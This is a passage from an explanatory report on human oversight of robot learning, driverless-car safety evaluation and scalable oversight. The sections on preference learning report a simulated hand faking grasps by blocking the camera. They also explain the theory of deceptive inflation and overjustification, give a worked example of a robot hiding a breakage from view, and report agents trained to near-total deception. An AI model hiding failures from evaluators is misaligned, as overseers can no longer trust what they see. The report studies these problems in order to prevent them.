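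Several 2026 systems try to learn more from each takeover. *RL Token* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, stores takeovers and the robot's own attempts together. *BEE* (2026) also keeps the action that the VLA proposed when the person stepped in, and learns the difference between that action and the person's. If the VLA proposed moving 5 centimetres forward and the person moved 3, the correction is −2 centimetres. *BEE* had the highest success rate on every task tested and needed the least human intervention on the real-world tasks.

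Chen and colleagues used models trained on human video, instead of human takeovers, to propose and rank corrections during this stage. Their system bases its proposals on similar moments in successful attempts. Without takeovers, the operator's reaction time no longer matters, but the corrections are only as good as the models' predictions.

### Taking over an unfamiliar body

A SpaceMouse works well for a single arm because it moves the gripper relative to its current position. *EXPO-FT* (2026) and *ReF-HIL* (2026) still use one. A humanoid with two hands and a moving waist needs far more inputs.

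*ROVE* (2026) describes takeovers on a humanoid with a 50-dimensional action space. A supervisor pauses the robot when they see a likely failure. A second person in a motion-capture suit and headset then matches the robot's posture as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the hands back while they adapt to the robot's position. Policies trained to copy these takeovers learned the hesitation too, and did worse than policies trained on demonstrations alone.

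*ROVE* therefore treats the recovery as starting only when the operator starts making steady progress. Everything before that, including the operator's fumbling, counts as leading to failure. A value function then picks the best actions from the rest. Over three rounds, successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 attempts at erasing a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 out of 30 at putting bread in a toaster.

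The paper criticises earlier methods, including HIL-SERL and RECAP, for assuming that corrections are good. The criticism fits RECAP better, because HIL-SERL's policy doesn't copy the corrections.

Pausing makes this kind of takeover possible, but only if the robot can stop safely. Pausing would not help while the robot is flipping food in a pan.

The easiest way to control a robot may also not produce the most useful recordings. In *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation*, Moyen, Krohn and colleagues (2025) had 20 people drive a wheeled robot around a kitchen, open a drawer and put a bottle in it. Half used a hand controller for the arm and a foot control for the base. The others used one hand controller for both, switching between gripper and whole-body modes. The group with separate controls was 169 seconds faster, with no clear difference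 in success.

The team then trained a policy on 50 recordings of drawer opening from each setup. The policy trained with the combined controls succeeded in four of five attempts, and the one trained with the separate controls failed all five. The researchers suggest that the separate controls produced movements in which the arm and base weren't coordinated, though five attempts each are too few to be sure.

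Operators took 142 seconds longer and had a heavier mental workload with a headset than with a screen. The team attributes this to poor depth perception, but people using the screen could also look directly at the robot, which a remote operator can't do. When driving, headset users often switched to cameras placed around the room, so the view from the robot's head was not enough for every part of the task.

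These demonstrations started from a prepared pose, but a takeover starts from whatever pose the robot is in, which may be one that no person can match. An operator could not have matched Atlas's pose when it carried the fridge with its torso turned backwards. If the fridge had slipped from half a metre up, it would have hit the floor in 0.32 seconds, before an operator with the delays above could have taken control.

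## The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp

In 2017, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people choose between short video clips of the robots' behaviour. One robot was supposed to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. People preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so training reinforced this behaviour.

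The policy did more of whatever earned a high score. This process doesn't require the robot to represent the evaluator or to try to mislead anyone.

### Learning a reward from choices between clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method. One of their reasons for developing it was that people find it hard to demonstrate behaviour for a robot with many degrees of freedom and a non-human body. Three processes run at the same time:

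1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model r̂.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from these attempts, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains to predict the person's choices.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

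P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Training minimises

L = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

over all the comparisons. P₂ is the predicted chance for clip 2, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the choice: 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, or a half each for a tie. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This allows for occasional slips, but not for a mistake that most people make in the same way.

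The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour. People can therefore judge how a body very unlike their own moves, at least when the result is easy to see.

People saw less than 1% of the robots' practice, and the reward model scored the rest. A mistake people make in judging a few clips can therefore shape all of training.

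OpenAI fixed the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It also acknowledged that, more generally, the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

### How often does a second view have to catch the fake?

A hypothetical example shows why training would favour a false grasp. Suppose a real grasp succeeds 60% of the time, and looks successful exactly when it is. A false grasp never picks anything up, but it looks successful 95% of the time because hovering in front of an object is easier than holding it.

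If a person compares one clip of each, the false grasp looks better in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of pairs, the real one looks better in 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%, and the rest are ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the false grasp wins 67.5% of the time, so the fitted reward model scores it 0.73 higher than the real grasp. Assuming that 10% of answers are random widens the gap to 0.82, because some of the votes for the real grasp are then attributed to chance.

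Now add a second view that exposes a share q of the false grasps that would have fooled the first camera. Feedback favours the real grasp once

0.95(1 − q) < 0.60

which means that q must be more than 1 − 0.60/0.95, or about 37%. The better the robot is at the real task, the less often the second view has to catch the fake.

| Success rate of a real grasp | Share of fakes the second view must expose |
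|---|---|
| 30% | 68% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 5% |

The incentive to fake a grasp is therefore strongest on hard tasks and early in training. Starting from a policy that already grasps fairly well, such as one trained on demonstrations, would reduce it.

If evaluators score an exposed fake as −1 instead of 0, the 37% threshold falls to about 18%. Spot checks could then be enough, such as having someone inspect the gripper after one attempt in five. False alarms raise the threshold. If the second view also leads evaluators to reject 10% of successful real grasps, and exposed fakes still score 0, it has to expose 43% of fakes.

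### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happens in an attempt, G(s) its true value and O(s) the view that reaches the evaluator. The evaluator thinks of the sequences of events, s′, that could lie behind that view and gives each a probability, B(s′ | O(s)). The apparent value of the attempt is the average over those possibilities:

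G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

Let J(π) be the average true value of a policy's attempts and J_obs(π) their average apparent value. People can only compare apparent values, so training maximises J_obs instead of J.

An attempt's overestimation error, E⁺, is how far its apparent value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation error, E⁻, is how far its apparent value falls below its true value. Each error is zero when there is no gap in that direction. Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's attempts and compare the policy with the truly best one.

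- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because people overrate it more.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J. It gives up real value to avoid being underrated.

The false grasp is deceptive inflation because its overestimation error is 0.95, compared with 0 for the real grasp, and its apparent value is 0.95, compared with 0.60. A dishwashing robot would be overjustifying if it held every plate up to the camera, and so washed half as many, because evaluators would otherwise doubt that the plates were clean. Neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification is defined in terms of intentions.

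The main theorem concerns cases in which the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are different. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so both sides of the equation increase. Either the average E⁺ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or the average E⁻ has fallen, which is overjustification.

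The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that comparisons are unlimited, and that people choose according to the formula above, with apparent values in place of true ones. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic picture of human judgement and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

The theorem also depends on evaluators not knowing the policy. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the robot behaved would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything. For example, an evaluator who knew that the hand only ever appears to grasp the object would not reward a clip that seemed to show a grasp.

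### A vase that breaks out of view

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose a household robot faces the same payoffs. It earns 1 point for laying the table. It can then stop, or take a vase out of a closed cupboard and try to put it on a high shelf, which earns another 10 points if it works and loses 5 if the vase breaks.

The robot can do this in full view or with its back to the camera, hiding the floor with its body. A vase on the shelf is visible either way. But if the vase breaks behind the robot, the evaluator sees an empty shelf, just as if the robot had never opened the cupboard. A hidden breakage subtracts 6 points instead of 5, because people would rather know when something breaks.

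In one of the table's two situations, the robot succeeds with the vase half the time, and an evaluator who sees an empty shelf thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden breakage. In the other, the robot succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| What the robot does | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
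|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after laying the table | **1.0** | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Tries in full view | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries with its back to the camera | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the robot succeeds half the time, it should try in full view, but training favours turning its back. With these values, training favours this behaviour, called deceptive inflation, whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 83%.

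Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. A robot that usually breaks vases should leave them in the cupboard, but a very suspicious evaluator takes an empty shelf as a sign of a hidden breakage. Training then favours trying to move a vase in full view, even though the robot breaks it nine times out of ten. This is overjustification, in which the robot chooses a worse action so that the evaluator won't suspect an even worse one.

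Experiments with software agents suggest that the incentive to hide things can be very strong. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained agents on three tasks, including online shopping, and rated them on only part of the record. Training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% on every task. The paper's own training method, designed for this situation, brought it close to zero.

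### What people misjudge when they watch robots

An evaluator can misjudge a robot because the evidence is out of view, because it is in a form people can't read, or because they don't know what good behaviour looks like on that body. Each problem needs a different remedy. The false grasp involved the first two, since the hand blocked the view of the contact and the flat image made depth hard to judge.

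Camera footage leaves out anything the camera can't detect, such as how hard a gripper squeezes. It also doesn't show what the experience is like from another position. In *Point of View* (2026), people rated a moving robot as more disturbing in a close first-person view than from a distance or from an outside observer's viewpoint. Someone judging footage shot from across the room might approve a route that bothers the person standing next to the robot.

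*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on readability. The researchers showed 210 people short clips of a four-legged robot and asked them what it would do next, such as turn left or let a pedestrian pass. The robot signalled its next action by leaning, crouching or moving a limb in some clips, and by lights, speech or text in others.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
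|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

People without a signal did no better than chance, which was about 17% with six answers to choose from. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, while people who saw the body movements were right three times as often but rated theirs at 4.2. Confidence is evidently a poor guide to which human judgements to trust.

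These people were predicting an action rather than judging its quality, and they watched online videos of a single robot. Still, the results suggest that written labels could help evaluators a great deal. The labels would have to come from something other than the policy in training, because a policy rewarded according to people's ratings could learn to write labels that make its actions look better than they are.

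The third problem, not knowing what good behaviour looks like on an unfamiliar body, is the hardest to study. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. In mid-2025, 9,341 people in six countries each watched 12 robot videos, some of them computer-generated. Without added information, they correctly judged whether a person was teleoperating the robot 52.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They answered "teleoperated" for 65% of the videos in which a person was operating the robot and 55% of those in which nobody was.

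Participants did even worse at judging what the robots could do. Only 27.9% of their answers about the range of tasks a robot could manage were correct, while guessing among the three options would have given about 33%. When asked whether a robot could do its task outside a laboratory, they were right 46.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They often overestimated the robots on both questions.

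Another group saw text that identified computer-generated videos and teleoperated robots and explained the visual clues. This raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for teleoperation and 1.2 points for the range of tasks. The gains were small even though the text gave the answer about teleoperation. Viewers may have ignored or disbelieved it. The participants were members of the public watching one institute's videos, and trained evaluators would probably do better.

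None of these three studies asked people to judge how well a robot had done something when it moved in a way no person can. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), which sets out design principles for humanoids, claims that people intuitively understand and predict movements like their own, but doesn't test this. If that is true, evaluators should be less reliable on a movement such as the Atlas humanoid's half-turn at the waist. They might mark it down because it looks painful, or fail to notice a straining motor because the posture looks fine to them.

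Marking the robot down for turning at the waist would push training towards overjustification. Suppose turning this way is worth 1 but looks as if it is worth 0.5, while shuffling round on its feet is worth 0.8 and looks as if it is worth 0.8. Training on people's preferences would then teach the robot to shuffle, and it would lose the benefit of a joint its designers included on purpose.

To test this directly, researchers could have people judge clips of the same task done by a human-like body and by a very different one, with a known fault in half the clips. If people missed more faults on the unfamiliar body, it would be worth showing them examples of good and bad movement to see whether they improved. Christiano and colleagues' backflips are a hopeful sign, although the judges were researchers who already knew the simulated robot well.

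### Would a second camera be enough?

The false grasp was the result of a badly placed camera. OpenAI fixed the problem with white lines, and a camera at the side would presumably have worked too. Whenever the missing fact is visible from another angle, looking from there is easy and is the first thing to try.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much another source of evidence can add. Two robot arms passed a cube from one to the other or put a peg in a socket, and a simple check based on joint data labeled each attempt a success or a failure. The check labeled 500 peg attempts as successes, but 159 of them had failed. Bedi then trained two programs to find the check's mistakes, one using the joints' velocities and the other using a camera image of the final scene.

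| Task | False successes found from joint data | False successes found from a camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

The joint data would probably do worse on a real robot, because Bedi added no sensor noise and the programs relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand. This strengthens the case for the camera.

A 94% catch rate is far above the 37% needed in the grasping example, but Bedi's failures were accidents. A scripted controller missed because the objects had shifted or were more slippery than usual, whereas training on human feedback favours misses that look like successes. Suppose the second camera exposes 94% of fakes on average, but one unusual way of holding the hand looks like a real grasp from both cameras nine times out of ten. If the robot finds that pose during practice, the pose will score 0.90 against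 0.60 for a real grasp, and training will favour it. The threshold therefore has to hold for the most convincing fake the robot can find, not for the average one.

Evaluators can partly keep up by judging new clips as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on early clips could lead to bizarre behaviour, such as a Pong player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which produced extremely long rallies. New feedback corrects mistakes that people can see, but it doesn't help with a fake that still fools them.

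Extra views are enough if at least one shows the fact that matters, people can interpret it, and no fake the robot could produce would fool people in every view too often. People can easily use extra views to check whether a jar is open or a box is empty. But no number of cameras around a fridge will show whether a gripper has cracked something inside it. Checking that takes a different sensor, with a display people can read, or a later test of whether the fridge still works.

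### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

If nobody can improve the evaluator's view, the training system can try to allow for the evaluator's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the robot hand as an example. If an evaluator praised a clip because they believed the hand was holding the ball, a system that models this belief can give credit for holding the ball rather than for hovering in front of it.

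This only works if the feedback contains enough information. Lang and colleagues proved exactly what remains uncertain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. Every value function G̃ that fits the feedback has the form

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any change in values that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator could form. (G′ must also correspond to some reward function.) They call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity.

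The vase example has this problem because a vase on the shelf looks the same whether or not the robot turned its back while putting it there. Suppose evaluators consider the two cases equally likely. If success with the robot's back turned were worth 10 points more and success in full view 10 points less, the average would stay the same, so people would give exactly the same feedback. A system that settled on these altered values would teach the robot to turn its back, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

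Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training on four versions of their software examples, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs were known exactly. Belief-aware training found the best policy in three versions, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, which corresponds to the vase with 50% success and 50% suspicion, the agent still hid its failures. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that version was also ambiguous.

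Sometimes a few better views can remove the ambiguity. Suppose evaluators care about two things, whether the robot is holding a cup and whether the cup has a dent. Their usual camera can't show dents, so they assume a 10% chance of one whenever the robot holds the cup. If they score these clips 1 point above clips in which the robot holds nothing, then

value of holding + 0.1 × value of a dent = 1

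Holding could be worth 1 and a dent 0, or holding 1.5 and a dent −5. More clips from the same camera would only repeat the equation, so they can't show which pair is right. But if evaluators also see a close-up of a dented cup in the gripper and score it −3.5, the two values must add up to −3.5, and only 1.5 and −5 satisfy both equations.

Lang and Forré's general condition is similar. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the views cover every combination of features that can occur. Evaluators don't need a close-up of every attempt, but the robot needs some way to detect dents in the attempts they don't see up close, such as a force sensor in the gripper.

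Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model lead to only small errors in the inferred values. But even a roughly correct model is difficult to get, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has a list of the features that people use. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to supply those features, but leave the idea to future experiments.

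## Judging driverless cars that see more than drivers do

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way. That is enough to judge them by how often people get hurt, without having to decide whether each action was right.

The cars have cameras, radar and lidar covering every direction. A lidar fires pulses of laser light and times the reflections, so a pulse that returns after 0.4 millionths of a second has hit something 60 metres away. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching from the shift in the echo's frequency, and works better than lidar in fog. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that cameras alone aren't enough and that several kinds of sensor are indispensable.

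### Learning from drivers who saw less

Companies record people driving cars fitted with these sensors, then train a policy to predict the driver's path from the sensor data. Waymo's researchers described one such policy, ChauffeurNet, in 2018. They trained it on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, but behaviour cloning alone wasn't good enough. They added examples in which they had nudged the car off course, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Waymo later combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation, which cut failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%.

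Suppose someone in dark clothes is crossing an unlit road, and a car approaches at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The lidar detects the pedestrian from 100 metres away, but the driver sees them only at 40 metres, in the headlights. For three seconds, the log shows a clearly detected pedestrian and a driver who doesn't slow down. A policy that clones the log learns not to slow down either. The same mismatch affected the radar robot's operators, but here the extra sensor can save a life. A penalty for collisions can correct this, because it doesn't depend on what the driver saw.

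The same logs are much better for predicting how other people will drive. Software that predicts whether the car in the next lane will brake for the pedestrian should assume that the car's driver will notice late.

### Which human driver?

The simplest standard for a driverless car is the crash rate of people who drive on the same streets. Some of them are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the car could beat their average and still be worse than a careful driver.

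Waymo therefore also uses a model of a better driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which another road user creates the danger and the software has to respond. The software's collisions, and the injuries they would cause, are then compared with the model's. The model's response time follows a straight line:

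response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. The researchers fitted the model to drivers who had their eyes on the road. Lowering the parameter *a* makes the model respond faster, much like picking a driver from a quicker percentile of the population. At 20 metres per second, reducing *a* by 0.2 seconds gives the model driver 4 more metres to brake, which makes the test harder to pass.

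NIEON can't provide a crash rate, though. Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and fully attentive, since even good drivers aren't always in that state.

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. When another car cuts in, the automated system should prevent any crash that a "competent and careful human driver" could have prevented. The regulation's model gives this driver 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 to start braking. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, keeps the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard. It also requires manufacturers to pass audits of their safety management, monitor their cars in service and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

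### 82% fewer injury crashes

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported Waymo's latest figures in September 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271 million miles, that is 841 fewer injury crashes. There were also 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The improvement varied a lot by type of crash.

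| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These figures count every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault, except when the Waymo car was parked. They come from reports Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles.

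A comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the company raises the human rate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. The method doesn't adjust for time of day, which also affects crash rates.

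The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the institute's July 2026 study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The institute has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

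The two studies differ on San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The studies evidently covered different crashes, but a reversal this large suggests that results for a single city depend heavily on what researchers count and compare. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers' crashes.

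Still, both studies found far fewer crashes, and only a very large error would reverse that result. The result is an average over surface streets. Waymo leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and it says it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

### Driving between the cones

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and resumed the trips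 on 25 June.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the problem came back, with at least eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars drove into a coned-off closure. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. If this is the same incident, the sources disagree about whether it happened before or after the update.

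That week, a Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for entering closed lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

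Better sensors probably wouldn't have prevented most of this. A line of cones is easy to detect, but understanding that it closes the lane is hard. Two earlier recalls show this pattern more clearly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses, then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out.

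An ordinary driver can judge the car well in these situations. Anyone watching would know it shouldn't be among the roadworkers.

### Remote assistants advise the car

When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, it can contact a person in a remote centre, who sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. That person may answer a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggest a lane or path. The car's software decides whether to follow a suggestion and does all the steering and braking.

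There are good reasons not to let the assistant drive. The video arrives late and the connection can drop, so a remote driver would have the same trouble with timing as an operator taking over a fast robot arm. The assistant also sees less than the car senses. But the assistant can often tell what a scene means, an ability the car lacks, and a slight delay does little harm when the car is already stopped.

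An assistant can also be wrong. According to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus in January 2026 and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Giving a person the final say on a question of fact adds little safety if they answer quickly from a poor view. A better rule would keep the car stopped if either its sensors or the assistant indicates that the signals are on.

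The freeway closures exposed a different weakness. The car requests help when it detects an unusual situation, so it may never do so if it misreads a closed lane as open. After the May events, Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered a construction zone, but this help comes when the car is already among the workers.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new standards for remote staff and a rule that lets emergency officials send companies a temporary "do not enter" zone, which their cars must leave or stay out of. With such a message, the software doesn't have to work out what a police officer's wave means. It would make sense to do the same for roadworks, although someone would have to keep the map of cones up to date.

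### Can results replace judging each action?

Crash statistics have a major advantage over human evaluations because nobody has to understand why the car acted as it did. If the car makes a manoeuvre that looks alarming because of something only its lidar detected, the manoeuvre counts against it only if someone gets hurt.

But outcome statistics need a lot of trials. If a car had harmful events at random at the human rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one would be e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a car has to drive about 3/r miles without a harmful event to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate.

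| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death, at an assumed round rate | 0.01 | 300 million |

The formula also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet running the same software. Seven cars drove between cones on the same day. If seven human drivers did that, the cause would be coincidence or a badly marked closure, but seven copies of one program can all make the same mistake in the same conditions. Waymo's 271.3 million miles also span many software versions, so a good record for the old versions doesn't rule out a dangerous fault in the newest.

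The freeway entries are strong evidence that statistics aren't enough to judge whether driverless cars are safe. A Waymo spokesperson said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it would have added nothing to the injury count even if the count had covered freeways. Regulators acted because they saw that the cars' behavior was dangerous, and Waymo's safety committee had stopped freeway trips in May for the same reason. Waymo relies on a safety case prepared before release, and doesn't treat crash rates as proof that a new version is safe enough.

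Few other robots meet the conditions as well as cars on city streets do. The conditions are many trials, failures that people can tolerate while the data builds up, and a fair human baseline.

- **Parcel-sorting robots** come closest. They repeat the task thousands of times a day, a dropped parcel costs little, and a warehouse can measure how often its human staff drop one.
- **Racing drones** qualify for speed, because races produce lap times for people and drones on the same track. They don't qualify for safety around spectators.
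- **The radar robot** can open as many boxes as its owners like, and mistakes are cheap. A person without radar is a poor baseline, but a person who opens every box can establish the right answer.
- **Household robots** lack a baseline. Nobody records how often people injure someone per hour of cooking or carrying laundry.
- **A humanoid lifting fridges** has too few trials so far, and one bad failure could kill somebody. Injury rates among human movers could provide a rough baseline, but they wouldn't show whether turning the torso 180 degrees made the lift more or less dangerous.

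Evaluators of household robots and humanoids will have to keep judging individual actions for years. Near misses can help, because they happen far more often than injuries. But someone has to decide what counts as a near miss, which again means judging behaviour that people can't fully see.

### What the car saw, or what a person could have seen

Take the pedestrian on the unlit road again. An alert driver who first sees them at 40 metres covers 20 metres in a one-second reaction time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over the remaining 20 metres, the driver hits the pedestrian at

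√(20² − 2 × 7 × 20) ≈ 11 metres per second

or about 25 mph. A car held only to the standard of a careful human driver could do exactly the same and pass, even though its lidar had detected the pedestrian three seconds earlier. Had it started braking at 95 metres, it could have stopped gently, at 2.1 metres per second squared. It seems clear that the car should have to use what it knew. Regulation No. 157 leans this way too, because besides describing its model driver, it requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

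Judging a car only by what it sensed would encourage manufacturers to escape blame by fitting worse sensors. The human standard is therefore a useful minimum. A car should respond to anything a careful driver could have seen, even if its sensors missed it, and to anything else its sensors detected.

A driverless car can often assign only a probability to what it has detected. Suppose the lidar returns a faint echo that is 5% likely to be a person and 95% likely to be a plastic bag. Emergency braking for every such echo would risk collisions from behind, but slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second delays the passengers only slightly and cuts the braking distance from 29 metres to 16. It is fair to judge the car by what a careful driver would have done with the same information, including its uncertainty.

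Investigators can answer that question afterwards, because the car records its sensor data and software can display a lidar scan as a picture. They can pause the replay when the car is 100 metres away and see the pedestrian, whom no driver could have seen from there.

The choice of standard makes no difference to the freeway closures, where any driver could have seen the cones.

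## Scalable oversight proposals applied to one robot task

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably when people can't judge the behaviour well unaided. Dario Amodei and co-authors introduced the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the main obstacle was that checking takes too much time. Their example was a cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, without a person checking every item. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for supervising systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's.

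Both obstacles arise in a made-up task in which a robot packs wine glasses into cartons and closes the lids. Sometimes it squeezes a glass too hard and leaves a hairline crack under its finger. The camera occasionally captures the glass jerking, but only the fingertip force record reliably shows the crack, as a dip lasting a few milliseconds when the glass gives. Otherwise, someone has to open the carton to check. Of every 1,000 cartons, 20 hold a cracked glass.

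| Proposal | What the person sees | What they have to trust | Evidence from robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and displays | A force graph with sudden dips marked | The sensor and the marking software | Yes, mostly for operators |
| Learned judge | A model's verdict on the video or log | That the model recognises this kind of failure | Yes, mostly for video |
| Checkable steps | A list of steps that passed or failed | That the steps cover everything that matters | Yes, with software doing the checks |
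| Debate | Two models' arguments and the evidence they cite | That a lie is easier to expose than to defend | None; text only |
| Weak labels | Scores from a model trained on people's imperfect labels | That the model didn't learn people's mistakes | None; mainly language models |
| Random inspection | The glasses in a few opened cartons | That the sample is random and large enough | Yes, such as booting a computer a robot assembled |

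### Putting the force on a screen

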